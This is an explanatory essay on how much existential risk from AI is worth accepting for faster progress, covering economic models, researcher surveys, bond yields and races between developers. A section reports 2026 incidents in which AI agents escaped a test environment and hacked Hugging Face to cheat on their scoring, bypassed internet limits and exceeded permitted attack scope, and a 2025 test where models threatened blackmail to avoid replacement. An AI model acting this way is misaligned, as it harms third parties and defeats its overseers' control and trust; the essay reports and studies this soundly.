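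Safety advocates have a stronger objection. Filters and secure software might stop a terrorist with an AI, but an AI much cleverer than its opponents could look for an attack nobody had prepared for. Defences also take years to build, and AI might improve faster. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if better defences were not enough. He first suggested liability for AI users, deployers and developers. If that also failed, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The largest AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week.

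Verdon would presumably see those bodies as the beginnings of the world government he fears. Buterin tried to limit their power by making the approval apply to every chip or none, so that no government could switch off its rivals' machines and keep its own running.

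## How small the risk must be before speed is worth it

Buterin's last resort is to cut the world's computing power for a year or two, which would also hold back whatever good AI was doing. Whether that is worth it depends on how large the risk is, how much good AI could do and how much the delay would improve safety.

A risk is *negligible* for a decision if removing it would not change the choice. If you had a 1 in 10 million chance of dying on the drive to the dentist, you would still go, so the risk is negligible for that decision. But it isn't negligible for deciding whether to wear a seat belt, because buckling up takes almost no effort and you wouldn't bother if crashes never happened. Similarly, a risk of extinction could be too small to stop people from building AI but large enough to justify waiting a year to reduce it.

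### How much risk is ten times the income worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, based on standard estimates of what people will pay to avoid dying. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

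Extra money also matters less to people as they get richer. Economists call the rate of this decline *relative risk aversion*. If it equals 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of your consumption adds the same amount to your well-being. If it equals 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so your well-being approaches a ceiling.

Suppose AI would either kill everyone, with probability x, or immediately multiply everyone's consumption by ten. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and let death have a value of 0 and a year of life today a value of 6.

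- With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c. At ten times today's consumption, that is 8.3.
- With relative risk aversion of 2, it is worth 7 − 1/c, which comes to 6.9.

People should accept the gamble if (1 − x) times the new value is more than 6. The risk x must therefore be below 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%, in the logarithmic case, and below 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%, with risk aversion of 2.

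Greater wealth would barely change the second answer. Even infinite consumption would raise the value of a year only to 7, so people should never accept a risk above about 14%. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year has no ceiling, so enough wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing and notes that many economists assume risk aversion above 1.

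In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone for each year it runs. With logarithmic utility, people should run it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start, because a 2% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption is equivalent to a 12% loss, which exceeds the 10% gain. Jones says he "completely made up" these annual risks to show how the model works. *The Economics of p(doom)* also finds that when risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

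Even people who agreed on the size of the risk would disagree about whether to take it. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption. That person should run the AI at an annual risk of 2%, but the average American should not.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than extra money does. If AI also doubled people's remaining years, the limits in the one-off example would rise from 28% to 64% and from 13% to 57%, without discounting years far in the future. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is close to the limit if AI only makes people richer, and far below it if AI also doubles their remaining years. Jones gets a similar result in a model that discounts the future and includes the growth expected without AI. With risk aversion of 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk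 from about 5% to 29%.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many would say extinction is worse. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model, and in his corrected code from August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### What a year's delay costs

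About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If AI would soon end nearly all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would let about 0.75% of the population die. Extinction would kill everyone, so a year's delay saves lives on net among people alive today only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by at least 7.5 points.

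A 15-year wait before new treatments reach patients would make little difference, because starting a year later would still delay them by a year. The share of deaths that AI would prevent matters much more. If it prevented only one in ten, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by just 0.075 percentage points. Most people who die in a given year are old. Unless AI could make them young again, they would gain only a few years, while extinction would take decades from almost everyone else.

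Delay also has to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. If researchers make no progress, waiting only leads to more deaths. Suppose the risk is 20% and researchers can remove a tenth of what remains each year. The first year of delay lowers the risk by two percentage points, which is well worth the wait. After ten years the risk is down to 7%, and another year would remove only 0.7 points, too little to justify waiting longer.

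### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Nick Bostrom, whose paper on the fragility of civilisation helped provoke e/acc, has since written one of the most detailed arguments for speed, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that they could expect to live about 1,400 more if AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy at any extinction risk x below 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 would be more than 40. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

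These limits compare building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting for safety research. If the risk starts at 1%, he finds that people should usually launch at once. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, he finds that people should wait eight months when the risk starts at 20% and about nine years when it starts at 50%.

The calculation above used the same 20% and the same rate of progress, but it recommended waiting about ten years. The difference comes from the death rate. Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Only about 0.75% of people actually die each year, because most people are young or middle-aged and will face most of their risk of dying later. Putting 0.75% into his formula gives a wait of about 11 years, or a little less if we account for people aging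 while they wait. Assuming a constant death rate matters less when safety research is faster, but here it accounts for nearly all of the apparent urgency.

In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system. He therefore recommends moving quickly until AGI exists and then, in many cases, pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely. He thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so competition would make that pause difficult. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into the military or into less cooperative countries. Computer chips could keep improving in the meantime, making AI advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

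In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Suppose a medieval alchemist had a potion with a 95% chance of killing everyone and a 5% chance of letting them live 1,400 years. Drinking it would give people an average of 70 more years, compared with 40 without it. By that reasoning they should have drunk it, and we would almost certainly not be here. Bostrom answered that he was working out what follows from one moral view, which he does not endorse as the whole truth. If so, it would be a mistake to cite 97% as a risk that humanity ought to accept.

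Jan Kulveit replied that besides long and healthy lives for themselves, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom pointed out that people also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a company should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before it launches superintelligence. Unlike a patient who agrees to risky surgery, the company would be risking everyone's life. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all.

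### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive today. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he counted everyone who might ever live and calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Counting future people changes the result a great deal, even if humanity never settles other planets. Suppose 800 billion people will be born if humanity survives, which is 100 times the number alive today. Extinction would then mean the loss of about 808 billion lives instead of 8 billion. If a year's delay does these future people no harm, it only has to lower the risk by 0.008 percentage points, or about 1 in 13,000, to be worthwhile.

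But delay could harm them by leaving humanity exposed to other dangers that AI might remove. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that imply about an 8% chance of existential catastrophe this century from engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers apart from AI. That is about 0.08 percentage points a year. If safe AI would end all of this risk, even someone who cared only about humanity's survival should refuse a year's delay that lowered AI risk by less than 0.08 points. Ord's numbers are personal judgements, though, and AI might make engineered pandemics more likely before it made them less likely. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

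Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, rejects the argument that the interests of future generations should settle whether speed is worth the risk. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says an AI that killed us would probably go on to build its own civilisation, whereas an asteroid that killed us might leave a lifeless planet. He thinks the AI outcome would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive today but would not leave the universe empty. He also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of today's decisions over billions of years, because a pause might only postpone an AI takeover. So he compares the people AI might kill with the people it might save. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered extinction risk by ten points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. Both answers fit the limit of 0.75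 points a year. He favours speed because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

David Denkenberger replied on the forum that a universe run by AI is extremely unlikely to be exactly as good as one run by people, so the long-term stakes are enormous. Barnett answered that people will probably lose control eventually anyway, and that preventing a takeover now would only delay that for a short time by astronomical standards. Denkenberger pointed out that this argument holds only if the eventual loss is practically certain. Suppose there is just a 1% chance that preventing a takeover now would let those 800 billion people live, and that the AI's own civilisation would be worth nothing. The expected number of future people is then 8 billion, as many as are alive today, so the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from 0.75 percentage points to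 about 0.4. With Bostrom's far larger numbers, the present generation would hardly count. Many people think a moral theory that gives this result is mistaken.

Other replies question Barnett's assumptions. Toby Tremlett noted that a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen might kill everyone before machines could run the power stations, in which case no AI civilisation would follow. Charlie Guthmann complained that Barnett treats the long-term harms as unknowable but the medical benefits as nearly guaranteed. Barnett could fairly reply that medicine in 2040 is easier to predict than civilisation in a billion years, but the medical benefits are no easier to predict than the chance that AI kills the people waiting for them.

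### Whether growth itself makes people safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually makes an existential catastrophe less likely over the whole of history, even if it raises the risk for a while. One reason is that people spend less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose current technology has a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year until somebody invents a reliable defence. The total risk is about 10% if that takes 100 years and about 5% if it takes 50. The other reason is that richer societies give up more consumption for safety. According to the December 2025 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero if any dangerous technology already exists.

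The first argument assumes that the danger builds up over time. If it comes from a single event, such as switching on the first superintelligence, reaching that event twice as fast doesn't halve the danger and leaves less time to prepare. The argument also concerns faster progress in every field, including defences, whereas accelerationists mainly want to speed up AI. The second argument assumes that society chooses a sensible amount of safety as it gets richer, but critics of the market claim doubt this. In a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals.

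Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in a 2023 paper on transformative technologies. As Jones summarises it, delaying adoption can be best if some of the harm is irreversible. For example, a technology might bring in $1 trillion a year for ten years but have a 20% chance of doing $20 trillion of permanent damage. Adopting it now would be worth $10 trillion minus an expected $4 trillion of damage, or $6 trillion. If a year's research would show whether it is safe, waiting would give an 80% chance of nine years' benefits, worth $7.2 trillion. But if people could stop after one bad year, with only $2 trillion of damage, adopting it immediately would be worth $7.8 trillion, more than waiting.

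Waiting helps in this example because people can learn about the danger without adopting the technology. Barnett thinks they mostly learn by using it, as they did with cars and aeroplanes, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it.

### Fast, but not at any risk

An accelerationist can want AI soon without sharing Verdon's near-zero estimate of the risk. Bostrom accepts that the risk could be large but still wants to reach AGI quickly, because he expects AI to save so many lives. He would pause before releasing AGI because of the risk, so he does not treat the risk as negligible.

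Someone who takes this position has to say how much risk is acceptable and which precautions are worth taking. They also need developers to take those precautions. Bostrom's plan requires a developer that has just built the most valuable product in history to withhold it for months while its rivals catch up.

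## What forecasts, market prices and AI behaviour say about the size of the risk

Anyone deciding how much risk to accept also needs a rough idea of how much there is. The evidence is indirect because there are no past cases to count. Researchers and forecasters have estimated probabilities, market prices partly reflect what investors expect, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real companies without permission.

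### What AI researchers think

The most quoted estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected responses from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It asked some of them how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered that question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very large numbers, which pulled the mean well above the median.

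AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account.

Researchers' views changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. People usually answer such questions with round numbers like 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median can jump five points when only a few of them change their minds. In the new survey, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% already gave at least 10% to outcomes that bad in 2023, depending on the question.

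The researchers also disagree widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more, and he concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". Verdon's near-zero estimate therefore has some support among researchers, but most think the risk is much higher.

### How much the question matters

AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question. According to its *FAQ*, all three had a median of 5% or 10% in 2023, so the result does not depend on one odd phrase. But the median was 10% for the version that named a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for the general version. The general version already covered loss of control, so its median should have been at least as high. Naming the cause probably made it easier to imagine. This supports Verdon's complaint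 that people find detailed stories of doom too convincing.

The researchers' dates are even less consistent. In the latest survey, they expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. The gap in the previous survey was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why machines that can do all of them would need another half-century to do the job. Researchers who give such different answers to similar questions about technology probably can't estimate the risk of extinction very precisely.

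People also misquote the result. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). But the question also covered a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. Both outcomes are existential catastrophes as usually defined, so the survey is still relevant to existential risk, but the 10% figure doesn't separate the chance of extinction from the chance of losing power.

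### Who answers

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey and got 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. A 10% response rate leaves a lot of room for bias. Worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. If everyone who didn't reply would have answered zero, which is surely too extreme an assumption, fewer than one in twenty of those invited would put the risk at 10% or more. The survey could also understate concern. It probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because they publish less than they used to, and some of them are very worried.

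Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI labs and has released 12 of them. In the released interviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade says its sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and many of them work on safety. People who think AI is harmless are unlikely to take safety jobs.

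Other groups give very different answers, depending on who is in them:

- At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the typical member of the audience put the risk at around 50% before the speakers began.
- A newspaper polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors at the same Swedish university gave 60% to 80%, while others thought the risk was low or declined to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.
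- In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century (Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*).

The Cybernews result is fairly close to AI Impacts' result, which is mildly reassuring about the larger survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered AI Impacts' question. Their agreement with the human median adds little further confirmation, because they learned from text that people wrote, some of it about AI risk.

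### Forecasters who have been right before

AI researchers know how AI works, but most have no record of predicting its effects on society. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought AI experts together with "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Participants spent months exchanging arguments and could earn money for persuading one another, but their views hardly converged.

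In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's population within some five-year period. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical work.

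| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | AI kills over 10% of people | AI causes human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | 2% | Not asked |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | 10% | Not asked |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, more than have died in any war or pandemic, but the survivors could probably rebuild. In 2022 the superforecasters thought extinction was about 18% as likely as a disaster on that scale, and the experts thought it was 25% as likely. If those ratios still held, the 2026 answers would imply an extinction risk of about 0.4% to 0.5% with slow progress and 1.8% to 2.5% with rapid progress. This conversion is rough because the 2022 and 2026 answers came from different groups of people, and it leaves out futures in which everyone survives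 but AI takes control.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports higher probabilities, but for a much milder event than extinction. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Between rounds, they read one another's anonymous reasons and could change their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. They gave dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, a 21.5% chance. The survey defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. These experts see a substantial chance of serious harm from AI soon, but people who agree with them could still hold almost any view about the risk of extinction.

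### Does a record of underestimating AI matter?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. AI Impacts' respondents also moved up their date for machines that do every task better than people, from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey.

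This is a reason to give more weight to the rapid-progress row of the table, where the risk is five times as high, but not to believe whoever gives the highest number. When the institute checked the tournament's early results, it found no clear link between how accurately people predicted the near future and how much they worried about extinction. A person can underestimate how quickly AI will improve at mathematics and still be right that people will keep it under control.

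The low estimates also give accelerationists less support than they seem to. A commenter on Hanania's post noted that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 4% with good safety measures and 20% without them, and sees a 75% chance that people will adopt them. Her overall estimate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20%, or 8%. If people decided against the measures because 8% seemed low, the risk would be 20%.

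*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams, an OpenAI employee, put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His estimate is extreme, but he made clear that it assumes no such safety measures, whereas the AI Impacts question and the tournament left people to make their own assumptions about future rules.

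The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is negligible for some decisions but not for others. If AI would soon end nearly all deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points to save lives on net, which is about twice the superforecasters' entire estimate. But at the cautious value of $1 million a life used earlier, it would be worth spending $10 billion to cut the risk by 1 in 800,000, or 0.000125 percentage points. So a superforecaster could reasonably oppose a pause and support a great deal of spending on safety.

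### What interest rates would look like

Verdon declined to give a p(doom), remarking that anyone who could predict the future of civilisation would be rich from the stock market. Asking people to bet on their beliefs is often a good way to test how seriously they hold them. If well-informed investors expected AI to kill everyone soon, their trades might show it.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save because they will need the money less then, and people who expect to be dead have no reason to save. In both cases, fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow. *Transformative AGI by 2043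 is <1% likely* (2023) adds that enjoyable goods might also become more expensive as people hurried to spend their money before they died.

The standard formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, becomes

r = ρ + δ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the chance of extinction each year, γ is relative risk aversion and g is the growth rate of consumption. Suppose impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 1 and consumption grows by 1.5% a year. Without any extinction risk, the real rate is 1% + 1.5%, or 2.5%. A 10% chance of extinction over the next ten years works out at about 1.05% a year, which raises the rate to about 3.6% for those ten years.

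The yield on a long bond is roughly the average of these yearly rates over its life. The table assumes that all of the extinction risk falls within the next ten years.

| What investors expect | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| No extinction and no boom | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| A 1% chance of extinction | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| A 10% chance of extinction | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| A 50% chance of extinction | 9.4% | 4.8% |
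| Growth of 10% a year, starting in ten years | 2.5% | 8.2% |

Thirty-year US government bonds that protect lenders against inflation yielded roughly 2.5% in 2025, up from less than zero in 2021. Most of that rise probably had little to do with AI, since central banks were fighting inflation and governments were borrowing heavily.

Investors were clearly not behaving as if they had a 50% chance of dying within ten years, which is evidence against Yudkowsky's view if investors know anything about the risk. But a 10% chance of extinction adds only about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year yield, and yields often move that much for ordinary reasons. The effect of a 1% chance would be too small to detect. We therefore can't use interest rates to judge whether Verdon's near-zero estimate is better than the 10% that a typical AI researcher gives.

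Low rates are also a problem for accelerationists, because the boom in the last row would be much easier to see in rates than a 10% chance of doom. If low rates show that extinction is unlikely, they also suggest that AI won't make us extremely rich. An accelerationist who cites the market on extinction therefore has to explain why it is wrong about growth.

In a 2025 paper, "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?", Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for quicker reactions in US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, the opposite of what growing expectations of either a boom or extinction would cause. In a simple model, the fall means that investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Perhaps the releases disappointed people who had expected more. But there were only a few major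 releases, and other news in the same weeks could also have moved yields.

### Why a correct bet on extinction does not pay

Verdon's remark assumes that someone who correctly predicted doom could profit from it. Suppose an investor is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2035 and bets against long-term bonds, expecting interest rates to rise. If other investors come to share her fear in 2033, rates rise and she has two years to spend her winnings. If nobody else believes her until the day it happens, she could pay to keep the bet open for nine years and never make a profit.

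She could borrow instead and spend the money now. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by 2030. If money otherwise earns 2% a year after inflation, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years, so the bet is good for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of doom is above 1 − 129/200, or about 35%.

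Someone who put the risk at 10% would have no reason to accept those terms. Even Yudkowsky couldn't borrow billions on them, because lenders would want to know how he would repay if he were wrong. A pension fund manager who believed him couldn't spend her clients' savings. So the people most afraid of AI have little influence on interest rates, which mostly reflect the beliefs of people who have never thought about the subject.

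Share prices are even weaker evidence about the size of the risk. An investor who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before a company pays any dividends should offer about 10% less for its shares. Investors' estimates of how much money AI companies will make differ by far more than 10%, so nobody could detect that discount in the share price.

Investors can also miss a disaster that many experts see coming. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020. The S&P 500 index of American shares kept rising to a record on 19 February, then lost about a third of its value in five weeks. Investors had recent epidemics to learn from and could make a fortune by acting early, but they have neither advantage when the risk is extinction.

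### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by browsing the web or running programs. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents when they escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test would score them and to cheat on it.

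The researchers running the test did not know this was happening, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that investigators could reconstruct it because the agents wrote so much down, including their step-by-step reasoning. A future system that left no record of its reasoning would be much harder to investigate.

Anthropic soon disclosed similar cases, in which three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The earliest case was in April (Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, during a training run, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, and OpenAI stopped the run (Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent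 bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found the same kind of behaviour in a full simulation. The institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra may attempt such attacks more often, or its attempts may succeed more often. Either would make unauthorised action more dangerous as models improve.

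Researchers have also seen models resist shutdown, but only in invented situations. In a 2025 Anthropic test, models read a fictional company's emails and learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid replacement.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK institute criticised much of this research in "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), comparing it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into the apes' behaviour. A model that blackmails a fictional executive might be continuing a familiar kind of story. That explanation is much less reassuring when the target is a real company, because the damage is the same whether or not the agents had any intentions.

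### From a break-in to an extinction

The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that an AI does not have to be alive to turn on people, which is a disputed step in the argument for loss of control. The agents attacked strangers because breaking in was useful for doing well on a test. Andreessen thinks a machine would have to come alive first. The agents also cooperated, which matters because a safety plan that relies on one AI reporting another won't work if both join in.

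The attack does not contradict Verdon's claim that present systems have little interest in their own survival. The agents were looking for information about the scoring, and the investigators' account gives no sign that they were trying to survive or gain lasting power. People eventually stopped them, and nobody died. An AI would need far greater abilities to keep control of the world against determined opposition than to break into one company.

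It is therefore hard to say how much the incidents should raise anyone's estimate. Suppose two people both think incidents like these are twice as likely in a world where AI eventually causes an existential catastrophe as in one where it doesn't. If one started at 5% and the other at one in a million, they should now be at about 9.5% and two in a million. They can accept every detail of the investigation and still disagree about the risk by a factor of almost 50,000, because their starting estimates differed by a factor of 50,000.

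Some specialists have become more worried. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

### Did the labs provoke it?

An accelerationist can answer that the labs caused the trouble. OpenAI told its agents to hack, the UK institute removed the safeguards, and Anthropic's staff made mistakes in setting up the tests. On this view, agents told to hack will sometimes hack the wrong target, and the incidents were expensive software errors that companies found and corrected like any others.

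This is a fair point about frequency, since a model that breaks out in 29% of simulated attacks with its safeguards off might almost never do so while answering a customer's emails. But the labs had set limits on what the agents could attack, and the agents exceeded them. The September incident is also harder to blame on a hacking test, because it happened in a training run. Customers want agents that keep trying when something blocks them, and that persistence is dangerous when the obstacle is a security barrier.

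The record on correction is mixed. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm by disclosing it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and later press accounts. This response was quick enough for a break-in, but a week would be a long time if the agents had been copying themselves around the world or helping somebody make a virus.

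Both sides could commit to predictions about future incidents. If the incidents come from clumsy testing, they should become rarer as labs improve their tests, even as agents become more capable and get access to more systems. If they come from training agents to succeed by almost any means, better agents should keep finding ways out that their developers did not expect. If incidents stayed rare for a few years while agents became much more capable, that would be real evidence for the accelerationists, provided that outsiders could check that the agents had behaved well and had not merely learned to avoid detection.

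## Whether racing makes developers take more risk: models and experiments

Developers discover that an agent is hiding something only if they take the time to look, and a company that fears a rival may feel it doesn't have time. Outsiders can't easily measure how much testing a company skipped because of a competitor, so researchers have studied races with mathematical models and, more recently, experiments with paid volunteers.

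### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

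A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is called "enmity". At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. This is true of a company whose owners care only about profit, even if they don't hate their rivals, because they would get nothing in either case. If the owners also value staying alive, e is lower.

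Suppose two teams are racing, neither knows how capable either team is, and e and µ are both 1. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, and one considers cutting its level to 0.79. Its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so this would raise its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI would be 0.01 less likely to work, which would lower its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety level, and its rival does the same calculation and follows.

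The two teams stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005 and neither team can do better by changing its level alone. The chance of disaster is then 50%, whereas a team with no rivals would choose full safety and run no risk. For n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

### More teams, less hostility and more knowledge

If each team knows its own capability, the answer changes. In the two-team example, a team now chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so weak teams gamble more. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, which is just enough to make overtaking not worth the runner-up's while. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

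| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
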